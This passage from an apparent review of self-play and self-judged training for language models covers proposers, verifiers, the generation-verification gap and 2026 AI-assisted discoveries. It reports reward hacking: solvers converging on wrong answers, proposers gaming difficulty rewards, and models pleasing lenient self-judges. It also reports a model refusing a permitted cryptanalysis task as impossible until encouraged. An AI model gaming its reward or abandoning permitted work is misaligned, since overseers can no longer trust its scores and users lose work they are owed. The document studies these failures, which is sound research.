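With this reward, the questions spread to 107 clusters. Mishra also reports accuracy 4.0 points higher than R-Zero's on AMC, an American school competition, and 3.7 points higher on Minerva. The gain on MATH500 was only 1.4 points, or about seven problems, and it disappeared when the 5 in the formula was changed to 3 or 8. Variety probably helps, but these results are modest evidence for it. Prism also depends on a map of mathematics drawn from human-written problems, so it can't reward a question for introducing a topic missing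 from the map.

The proposer can also fail by writing artificially complex problems. If its reward depends only on the solver's success rate, a problem that is hard because it needs a new idea can earn the same reward as one that is hard because it has many clumsy conditions and long arithmetic. The second kind is easier to write. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues add a guide to self-play for theorem proving, to steer the proposer towards worthwhile problems. Jiang reports in *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) that when Bailey's team removed the guide and rewarded the proposer only through the prover's success rate, the proposer collapsed into writing artificially complex problems.

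Other problems leave the solver with nothing to learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, point out that Absolute Zero's proposer tends towards trivial programs that return their input unchanged. At the other extreme, factoring the product of large primes has an answer, but the solver learns nothing from a failed attempt about how to find it. Liu and colleagues argue that a loop can keep improving only if each round's data contains more structure that the current model can learn. They estimate this structure with Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity.

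In small experiments with Absolute Zero's three types of problem, induction gave the most learnable structure. When they ran the loop for several rounds, the amount fluctuated sharply instead of rising. Liu and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Update the proposer and verifier whenever the solver improves, so that they don't fall behind.
- Give the model more parameters or more time to reason as the problems get richer.
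- Have the proposer look for outside documents and environments that suit what the solver currently needs.

This is a sensible list of remedies, but their experiments identify the problem without testing whether the remedies fix it. Their measure also has the same weakness as epiplexity in Finzi and colleagues' chess experiment, because a model can learn a lot of structure that doesn't help with the task.

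### Useful problems are rare

Even a proposer that avoids these failures may write few useful problems. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, counted a problem as useful if the solver got it right one, two or three times in eight attempts. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote induction problems like those in Absolute Zero, and 10.1% of them were useful for training a 3-billion-parameter solver, but only 5.3% for a 7-billion-parameter solver. A self-improving loop faces this difficulty because a fixed proposer offers fewer useful problems as the solver gets stronger.

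When only 5.3% of proposed problems are useful, finding one can take about 150 attempts by the solver. That is practical for short programs, but a single attempt to fix a bug in a large codebase can take tens of minutes. Wolf and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to predict whether a problem would be useful. They then trained the proposer to write problems that the probe predicted would be useful, without running the solver. The share of useful problems rose from 5.3% to 12.6% for the larger solver, and from 9.8% to 19.6% for software bugs.

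The proposer again drifted towards a single topic, this time because it had learned what one probe scored highly. Training several probes and using the lowest of their scores reduced the drift and kept most of the gain. A probe trained once will go out of date as the solver improves, so a long-running loop would have to keep collecting new solver attempts.

An ordinary program can sometimes replace the proposer. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) used generators with adjustable settings. For Countdown, one setting might give four numbers up to 10, and another six numbers up to 100 with a larger target. The training software scores each setting with the same formula as Absolute Zero's proposer reward, favouring settings whose problems the solver sometimes gets right but often gets wrong. It also makes small changes to those settings and occasionally tries random ones.

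Solvers trained this way kept improving after those trained on a fixed pool of problems had levelled off. On one task, DICE, they reached a final score of 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the fixed pool. This suggests that when a loop stalls, the solver may need only the right problems to keep improving. However, a person had to write each generator, and each one produces only one family of problems, so becoming excellent at Countdown doesn't lead the solver to any other kind of problem.

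### Forgetting, and one step of memory

A solver can also forget old problems while it trains on new ones. In November 2026, Jiang analysed how much forgetting a loop can tolerate, using a mathematical model that Chen and Li introduced earlier that year. Each problem is a point in a network, and similar problems are linked. A problem counts as known if the solver's success rate on it is at least p. The model also assumes that the solver's success rates on linked problems differ by at most p/2.

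In each round, the proposer moves from the current training problems to others nearby. The loop discards any that the solver gets right less than p/2 of the time and trains on the rest. After training, the solver can solve all but a share ε of these problems, but it may forget anything outside the current training set. The question is how large ε can be before the set of problems it can solve stops growing.

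Chen and Li proved that when the proposer follows a random walk, the known set grows exponentially if ε is below Φ²/2. The conductance Φ measures how easily a random walk leaves any finite group of problems, and it is low in a network with long narrow passages.

Jiang studied a branching network in which three passages meet at each junction, and each passage is a chain of L steps. A proposer that sees only nearby links and success rates can't tell which direction along a chain leads to new problems. It drifts back and forth, taking about L² rounds to cross a chain that it could cross in L by going straight. Jiang proved that, for any fixed distance the proposer can see, forgetting can stall every such proposer once ε is on the order of 1/L².

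Remembering a single earlier problem changes this. If the proposer stores the problem it has just come from and never steps straight back to it, the known set grows whenever ε is below

1 − 2^(−1/L), or about 0.69/L

Each junction offers two ways forward, so the number of problems at the frontier would double every L rounds if the solver kept them all. The solver loses at most a share ε of them in each round, so the frontier grows if 2(1 − ε)^L is greater than 1. With chains of 10 steps (L = 10), a proposer with this memory can tolerate an error of 6.7%, while forgetting can stall a random walk at an error of less than 0.2%.

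Practising old problems helps a proposer only if it has a direction. If half of each round's training goes to problems from earlier rounds, the proposer with memory tolerates an error of at least 50%, regardless of chain length. The random walk can still stall at an error on the order of 1/L².

Jiang shows that simplified versions of the reward rules of R-Zero and Absolute Zero fit the memoryless description. This could explain why loops that choose problems by success rate alone stop early. A success rate of 50% might mean that a problem is new and slightly too hard, or that the solver used to know it and is forgetting it.

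The theorem's setting differs greatly from those systems, though. It assumes that the solver forgets in the most damaging way possible and that the network is a tree. The general bound for memoryless proposers also contains a constant of 6 × 10³¹, so it rules out nothing unless the chains are astronomically long. The bounds for the random walk and for the proposer with memory hold at every length, and they support recording where each problem came from, which takes almost no effort to try.

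### Tasks for agents

Many tasks for AI agents consist of changing something, such as a calendar or a program's code. A proposer can explore the environment before it sets a task, which solves some of the difficulties with written problems.

In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer carries out each task before passing it to the solver. The proposer explores the environment, sets a goal, works towards it and saves a copy of the environment's state at important points. Then it writes a description of what it did. The solver starts from the original state and is given only the description. It earns the full reward if it reaches the same final state, and otherwise a share of the reward for each saved state it reached.

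The proposer has shown that the task is possible, and the saved state serves as the answer key. Describing a completed task is also easier than carrying it out on request, so the proposer can set tasks that the solver often fails. The partial rewards reduce the number of silent groups, because attempts that all fail can still earn different amounts. By the end of training on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, 22% of the solver's attempts earned nothing, compared with 39% without the saved points.

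The table compares the percentage of tasks completed after training on self-set tasks with the percentage after training on human-written ones. ALFWorld is a household described in text, and ScienceWorld is a text-based science environment. The model has 4 billion parameters in those two and 30 billion in AppWorld.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
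| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Training on human-written tasks still worked better than self-play, but by only 3 points on AppWorld, whose creators had spent five months producing its data. Self-play followed by training on human-written tasks gave the best results. Some of that advantage may come from longer training, since the 200 steps of self-play were added to 150 steps on the human-written tasks.

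During training on AppWorld, the proposer also came to spend fewer turns exploring and more carrying out its task, and the average number of saved points per task rose from about 0.8 to 2.3. The proposer earned a bonus for each point, so the increase alone proves little. But Liu and colleagues traced its actions and found that a larger share contributed to the final result than in runs without saved points, so it wasn't just padding its tasks with irrelevant steps.

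Wei, Sun and colleagues applied self-play to software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One model introduces bugs into real codebases and then tries to repair them, and tests check whether each repair works. The model gets the highest reward for introducing bugs that it repairs sometimes but not always. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real reported bugs, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Self-play scored higher than reinforcement learning on human-written tasks throughout training, even though the benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language and the self-play problems did not.

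This is the most favourable comparison for self-play, probably in large part because of the codebases. Each one contains thousands of decisions by human programmers, so a proposer that breaks something in it gets a realistic problem with almost no extra work. The loop needs no human-written problems, but it draws on a great deal of human work. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of Explorer-Zero's environments. In both cases, the proposer starts from something that already has structure, which can make its problems less empty than purely invented ones.

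### Stepping stones to unsolved problems

These systems reward the proposer for problems of medium difficulty, in the hope that practice on them will eventually let the model solve harder ones. None of them directly targets problems the model can't solve. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026) tests whether a model can deliberately create practice problems that help it learn to solve those.

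The experiment starts with mathematics problems that a model failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems makes little progress because almost every group of answers provides no training signal. One copy of the model, the teacher, writes practice problems with answers. Another copy, the student, trains on them and then attempts some of the hard problems. The teacher's reward is the student's improvement on the hard problems.

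The teacher learned to write problems that helped the student solve some of the problems it had always failed. This reward also worked better than the usual ones based on the difficulty of the practice problems, and it avoided much of their instability and loss of variety, probably because a teacher can't easily earn it with clumsy arithmetic or a hundred versions of the same question. The drawback is that experimenters have to train a student to measure how useful a set of problems is. A guide like Bailey and colleagues' takes less compute because it can reject a bad problem before anyone trains on it, but it relies on the model's judgment instead of a measured improvement.

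The important finding for the elicitation ceiling is that a model can write useful stepping stones to a problem it cannot solve. Textbooks contain many exercises that build up to harder ones, so a model that has read many textbooks may know what an easier related problem looks like. Sceptics could say that pretraining supplied this ability too, but the ceiling claim is about which problems a model can learn to solve. If one ability from pretraining can extend another, we can't use the base model's success rate on a problem to determine whether the model could learn to solve it through self-training.

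It is unclear how far the student went past its ceiling, because this experiment, like Wang and colleagues', allowed only 128 attempts. The base model could probably have solved some of the "unsolvable" problems with the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed. A stronger test would start from problems that the base model had failed thousands of times, and would compare the method with direct training on those problems using the same amount of computing.

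The practice problems could be useful even when the teacher's answers to them were wrong. Clear, well-posed questions mattered more than correct answers, perhaps because a student can still learn a method from a sensible question. But the hard problems that determined the teacher's reward did have correct answers, so the loop still had a reliable measure of progress.

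## Where the judgement of correctness comes from

Even if a model can write its own practice problems, something still has to judge which answers are right. That judgement may limit self-training more than the base model's coverage does.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. With a proof checker, that one success is enough to learn from. A verifier that accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones would accept the right answer and about ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers would be right. Drawing more samples doesn't raise that percentage, because right and wrong answers keep arriving in the same proportion.

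Training on the accepted answers would still work if the verifier's mistakes were random. One round would take the model from 0.1% right to 9%, and a second would take it to 91%, because each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 100. But if the verifier accepts the same wrong answer every time, training makes that answer more common just as fast as the right one. Whether a verifier repeats its mistakes therefore matters more than how often it makes them, and a model that marks its own work will probably accept the same mistakes it made in producing it.

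### From proof checkers to the model's own opinion

The table lists four common verifiers, roughly from the most to the least independent of the model.

| Verifier | Where the verdict comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or program run | fixed rules that training can't change | works only for formal proofs and programs |
| Answer key | a solution somebody already has | needs solved problems, and ignores the reasoning |
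| Majority vote | the model's most common answer | fails when the most common answer is wrong |
| The model's own scoring | the model's opinion of an answer | shares the model's misconceptions |

AlphaProof's proof checker and Absolute Zero's Python interpreter can verify solutions to problems that nobody has solved before. An answer key is just as independent of the model, but it covers only problems with known answers.

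Majority vote needs no answer key and often works well. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many different mistakes, a vote over enough samples will almost always pick the right answer. But if one mistake turns up 45% of the time, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick that mistake.

Freezing the verifier makes it slightly more independent of the model being trained. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a model sets itself open-ended tasks based on documents, and a frozen copy of the starting model marks the answers. Training can't corrupt the frozen copy, but the copy also keeps its original errors, which may be why J-Zero levelled off sooner with a frozen judge.

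### The generation-verification gap

Training on a model's own verdicts can help only if the model recognises good answers better than it produces them. Two papers from December 2024 gave this idea its current form. In one, Huang and colleagues based their theory of sharpening on it, and used the term "hidden knowledge" for what a model can recognise but rarely produces.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the difference between recognising and producing into a measurement. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that a model f produces, and let f_g be the same answers after a verifier g has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

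gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

In self-judged training, the same model writes the answers and judges them. If 40% of its answers are right, and 57% of the ones it accepts are right, the gap is 17 percentage points. One round of training can add roughly that much to the model's accuracy, provided the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers accurately.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem from base models of many sizes and had each model score its own answers. They measured the gap between the accuracy of the answers a model scored highly and the accuracy of all its answers. On school mathematics, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models, even though they solved some of the problems. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the gap, as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute.

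Filtering made almost no difference on trivia questions at any model size. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed that by less than a point. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check an answer that depends on it.

On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, only models with at least 70 billion parameters gained from filtering, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Their gains were large, with Qwen-2 72B rising from 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of mathematical checking in pretraining but little checking of sudokus. If so, the ability to verify also depends on pretraining, and a model can't fall back on it as a separate resource when its coverage runs out.

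### Why self-judged training stops

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to some problem are right, 40% contain obvious errors, and 20% contain errors that are convincing to the model. When the model verifies its own answers, it accepts all the right ones, all those with convincing errors, and a quarter of those with obvious errors. Each round, it trains until its new answers have the same mix as the ones it accepted.

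| After round | Right | Convincing error | Obvious error | Gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | |
| 1 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 17.1 points |
| 2 | 64.0% | 32.0% | 4.0% | 6.9 points |
| 3 | 66.0% | 33.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 66.5% | 33.2% | 0.3% | 0.5 points |

Accuracy rises because the verifier removes obvious errors, and by the third round hardly any are left. The verifier accepts right answers and convincing errors at the same rate, so right answers remain exactly twice as common as convincing errors and accuracy can never pass two-thirds. Checking against an answer key would remove the convincing errors too, bringing accuracy to 100% in a single round.

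In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the first-round gain in accuracy came from the models learning to put their answers in the required format, which isn't self-improvement. Pass@k rose at small k and fell at large k. Song and colleagues think this may happen because the models fail to recognise rare right answers and settle on common wrong ones.

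The example assumes that the verifier never improves. If training also taught the model to spot the convincing error, the gap would return. But a better generator also makes verification harder. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator, whose mistakes were harder to detect.

Some methods called self-play level off because they aim at a fixed target. In SPIN, a model trains to prefer an expert's answer over one written by its previous version. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that this amounts to imitation. Under ideal conditions, each round brings the model's answers closer to the expert's, until the two are indistinguishable and the model has nothing left to learn. When they trained Qwen3-4B for six rounds with their own version of the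 method, the model's average score on four general benchmarks levelled off after the third round.

Their analysis also covers repeated training against a fixed source of preferences, where the model approaches whatever that source favours. It doesn't cover Absolute Zero, because an interpreter can check answers to harder and harder problems without giving the model a fixed set of answers to imitate.

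### Filtering problems and marking answers

In self-play, a verifier can decide which problems enter the training pool and mark the solver's answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two jobs in *Survive or Collapse* and found that deciding which problems enter the pool mattered more.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on a version of Absolute Zero's deduction task, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. A gate runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, anything in the right format is admitted.

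The solver was rewarded either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreement among its own answers. For the agreement reward, the solver answered 16 times, and an answer given by k of the 16 attempts earned k/16. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, judged against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

Pu and colleagues built a second version of the task in a tiny made-up language with 15 operations, in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. They ran seven of the eight combinations on both tasks. The last two columns give the solver's accuracy after training.

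| Gate | Solver marked by | Proposer marked by | Python | Made-up language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| On | interpreter | interpreter | 71% | 61% |
| On | agreement | interpreter | 67% | 63% |
| On | agreement | own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | interpreter | interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | interpreter | own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | agreement | interpreter | 0.2% | 38% |
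| Off | agreement | own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, marking by agreement did almost as well as marking by the true output, presumably because mistakes in following a clear program tend to differ between attempts, while right answers match. These runs still depended on an outside verifier, because the interpreter had tested every program before it entered the pool. The gate ensured that each program had an answer, without revealing it to the solver.

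With the gate off, the two kinds of solver failed in different ways. A solver rewarded for agreement can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. On the Python task, such solvers reached nearly perfect agreement and almost no accuracy within about 200 steps. They cannot recover, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. Agreement was also easiest on ambiguous problems, so the worst data earned the highest rewards.

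Solvers marked by the interpreter collapsed because the proposer filled the pool with programs that have no stable output, such as ones that print a set's items in whatever order Python stores them. Such programs can't exist in the made-up language, and solvers marked by the interpreter there stayed near their starting accuracy. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested was enough without the gate. That is right if "enough" means enough for the solver to learn, but a truthful reward did prevent collapse on the second task.

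In Python, with the gate off and the solver marked by agreement, the solver collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer was marked by the interpreter than when it was marked by its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that a proposer with access to the truth writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver's answers to converge, whether or not they are correct. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In the made-up language, the solver finished at 38% with the interpreter-marked proposer, well above the 18% it reached with the proposer marked by its own claims.

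They also let the gate admit a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. When it admitted 5% of them, the solver's agreement began to drift away from its accuracy during training, but its test score hardly changed. The score was still 65% when the gate admitted 20%, but only 0.4% when it admitted 40%. Even at 40%, the average over a broader set of tests was slightly above its starting level, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

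Even with a perfect gate, the solver stopped improving once it had used up the older problems in the pool. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the pool, mostly because they were no longer of the right difficulty.

### The distance from true answers

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared self-judged training with training on true answers, using Knights and Knaves logic puzzles. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, so her statement is false and Bob must be a knight. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

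The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and marked each one several times. The researchers dropped solutions with mixed verdicts and trained the model to prefer the solutions it had accepted over those it had rejected. In a variant with revision, the model criticised a rejected solution and tried again. The training puzzles had two to five people, and the test puzzles had up to eight. The table shows results for Gemma 3 4B, an instruction-tuned model.

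| Training | Marked by the model | Marked with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round, 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| One round with revision | 42.2% | |
| Three rounds, 2–3 people | 44.1% | |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 44.8% | 53.3% |

The self-judged rounds on easy puzzles gained 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points, much like the worked example above. The 0.8-point gain appeared only with the best of four settings for how strictly to filter the verdicts. With the other three, the model was worse after the third round than after the second.

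The mixed runs are more informative. The model reached 53.3% when it marked its own answers to the easy puzzles and then trained on harder ones with true answers, the same score as with true answers throughout. When it instead had true answers for the easy puzzles and marked its own answers to the harder ones, it reached at most 48.0%, barely above the 46.6% it had after the easy ones. Its own judgement was good enough on puzzles it could already solve fairly well, but added little on the harder ones, where a self-improving model would need it most.

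This only partly supports the claim that the verifier sets the limit. Even with true answers at both stages, the model solved only 28% of puzzles with six to eight people, so perfect marking wasn't enough.

Self-judged training also seems to require some initial ability. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma rose from 7.8% to 8.4% at best, and most settings made it worse. The 12-billion-parameter version, using revision, rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, almost matching the 53.6% it reached with true answers. This is the study's most encouraging result, and it suggests that the gap between the two methods may shrink as models get better at criticising their own work. However, both figures come from a single stage of training. A second stage with true answers added nearly seven points for the 4-billion-parameter model, so self-judged training might also fall behind for the larger model in a longer run.

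Qi and colleagues found that self-judged training raised accuracy on one attempt but left pass@32 largely unchanged, as would be expected from sharpening. When they trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a broader collection of reasoning problems, including proofs and science questions without checkable answers, its MATH500 score rose by only 1.6 points. They suspect that the model couldn't tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones, though the change of problems could also explain the small gain.

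### Open-ended research

Research is harder to judge than any of these puzzles. A paper can have working code and a clear argument and still answer the wrong question. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, tried to build a loop for such work in which Qwen3.6-27B does the task, judges the results and improves the method. One cycle has four steps:

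1. The model writes a workflow, a text that divides a research task among several copies of itself and specifies what each should report back.
2. It carries out the task, compares the result with its best earlier one, and revises the workflow in the light of its own comments. It repeats this step many times.
3. It runs the best workflow 18 times on each task and ranks the results.
4. It trains on the records of the top 15 runs, with the workflow removed from the prompt, so that it learns to work this way without instructions.

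The tasks were small projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the results but took no part in the training. On three tasks the model hadn't trained on, they preferred the trained model's work to the base model's in 53.9% of verdicts after one cycle and 69.9% after two.

The model also became a better judge, although it had trained only on doing tasks. Its verdicts agreed with those of the two outside models 73% of the time at first, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. This is the most hopeful result for self-judged training, because a gap that would close with a fixed verifier can stay open if the verifier improves too. But agreement with stronger language models doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since all three models may overrate the same weak paper.

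Much of the first cycle's gain seems to have come from a habit the base model could have adopted on request. Across eleven tasks, including the eight used for training, the outside models preferred the trained model's work in 62.4% of verdicts. When Lee and colleagues told both the trained and base models to organise a team of specialists, the share fell to 53.5%. They say the base model could already coordinate in this way and that training made it do so unprompted, which is a fairly clear case of elicitation.

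On public benchmarks, the trained model finished more work without doing it better. In MLR-Bench, the model has two hours to write a complete machine-learning paper, and a missing paper scores zero. The average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10 over the two cycles, while the number of papers delivered rose from 31 to 50 out of 60. Among delivered papers, the average fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. The extra papers may have been on harder topics, so quality didn't necessarily decline, but there is no sign that it improved. AstaBench, another research benchmark, showed the same pattern, and scores on two programming benchmarks dropped by one to two points.

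Finishing on time is a useful improvement, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish a consistent gain across research tasks, and two cycles are too few to show whether the improvement would continue. Most of the self-judged loops described above were also still improving after two rounds.

They argue that the judge wasn't the main bottleneck in their loop, because replacing only the judge with GPT-5.5 sped up the search for good workflows less than replacing both the judge and the part that proposes revisions. This is evidence that the verifier isn't the only limit, at least early on, when the model can already recognise the next improvement but has difficulty thinking of it.

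### When the model learns to please the judge

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. The solvers that agreed on wrong answers in *Survive or Collapse* are a simple case. Reward hacking is harder to notice in open-ended work, because the score rises and there is no answer key to check it against.

The risk grows as selection gets stronger. Song and colleagues ran tournaments in which a model repeatedly compared two of its own answers and kept the one it judged better. Each further round generally improved accuracy by less than the one before, because the wrong answers that survive are the ones the model is most likely to mistake for correct. The models also scored their own answers generously. On a scale from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

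Combining several kinds of self-assessment helps a little. For Qwen-2 72B, the gap was 2.5 points with the best single check and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass three different checks. But the same model performed all three checks, so they would probably miss the same deep misconceptions.

Lee and colleagues' loop left little room for reward hacking, because the model kept 15 of every 18 runs for training and went through only two cycles. Stricter selection over many more cycles might bring larger gains, but it would also favour papers that exploit the judge's weaknesses. Outside checks could catch some of these papers. For example, a program can rerun the code behind a reported result or test a trading strategy on data the model has never seen. The model itself would still have to judge whether the experiment was worth doing.

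## Whether discoveries new to humans show that the ceiling has been passed

In 2026, systems built on language models found machine-checked proofs for problems that people had failed to solve for decades. They also found a serious weakness in a cryptographic scheme that experts had reviewed for two years. These discoveries are strong evidence against the human-data limit. They are weaker evidence about the elicitation ceiling, which depends on what the base models could have done with the same help.

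### Three discoveries

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, except some easily located ones, lie on a single line. The function's zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a trillion is off by at most about 1.1 million, out of 37.6 billion.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.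 Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A month earlier, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI had announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment it is far less concentrated than in the worst case. According to Yang Liang's DoNews report *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (2026), mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October and had a Lean version of the proof the next day.

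The third discovery is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency was considering as protection against future quantum computers. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended. Leiden University, whose researchers helped design HAWK, acknowledges the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

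The human-data limit therefore doesn't hold in these fields. The models can't have copied the Riemann proof from their training text, because nobody had a valid one. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page attempt without AI, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that volunteers who formalised it found 293 false statements and a crucial step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

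*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, a move by AlphaGo against Lee Sedol that astonished professionals. Move 37 may be a real example of a discovery that was new to humans but below the elicitation ceiling. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000. Someone sampling moves from a network that only imitated people would have found it after about 10,000 tries, but they would also have needed a way to recognise that it was good.

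### What the people contributed

Alpöge described the collaboration in a letter released with the proof. In a passage that Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re: Riemann*, he recalls that he had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis decades later, and had learned every tool that might be relevant. He had found a simplified "toy" problem that combined two very different ideas, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he said, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

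Alpöge gives one example of what Claude added. The proof derives from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an easier problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated 50 times, there can be at most 20 solutions.

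Repetition of this kind is hard to find among whole numbers. The toy problem led Alpöge and Claude to imitate the repetition with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, so primes up to a million would need 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and he says there were tens of such moments.

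Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without him. That may well be true. Choosing the right approach can help a model as much as the opening of a known solution did in Beliaev's experiments. But Alpöge's account also credits Claude with steps that he didn't foresee, so Claude did more than fill in the details of his plan. (He works for the company that sells Claude, which is a reason for some caution about his praise.)

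Human expertise explains much less of the HAWK attack. The researcher who worked with Claude had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Anthropic says the human input was mostly project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas.

In a second project, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, the people mainly kept Claude from giving up. AES encrypts data in at least ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to learn how secure it is. Claude at first refused to look for a better attack because it considered the task impossible. An Anthropic researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems, and over the next three days sent three more substantive messages, none containing cryptography. Claude eventually found an attack on seven rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous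 best.

Without that encouragement, the same model might have failed a thousand times in a row, and an experimenter could have concluded that it was incapable of the attack. A model's measured ceiling depends on how hard people have tried to get it to succeed.

### New combinations of known ideas

Six weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros all lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could be, but not necessarily on the line. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians who studied the proof said it needed no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas."

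The HAWK attack is similar. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's underlying structure could attack it, and Claude found one. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's assessment, concludes that the attack uses well-known tools more thoroughly than people had and involves no fundamentally new mathematics.

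It is less clear whether the other two proofs contain new concepts. Yang Liang describes the key to the local smoothing proof as a newly constructed auxiliary equation, which could be anything from a clever variation to a new idea. Alpöge calls one of the ideas in his toy problem "new and shocking", but two days after the announcement Marcus had heard of no new techniques or concepts. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thought the proof was too long and rough to judge yet.

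McBurnett reports that Anthropic researchers working with Claude have since cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, and that a company called Axiom has extended the method to related problems. The extension relies on three published theorems that Axiom has not formalised, but it suggests the proof contains a reusable method and isn't just an enormous calculation.

Recombining known ideas can still take a model past its elicitation ceiling, because most combinations are useless and there are far too many to try. A mathematician who knows 1,000 techniques can choose five of them in about 8 trillion ways. The mathematicians can't tell from reading the proofs whether the base model would have needed a few thousand attempts or trillions to reach the right combination.

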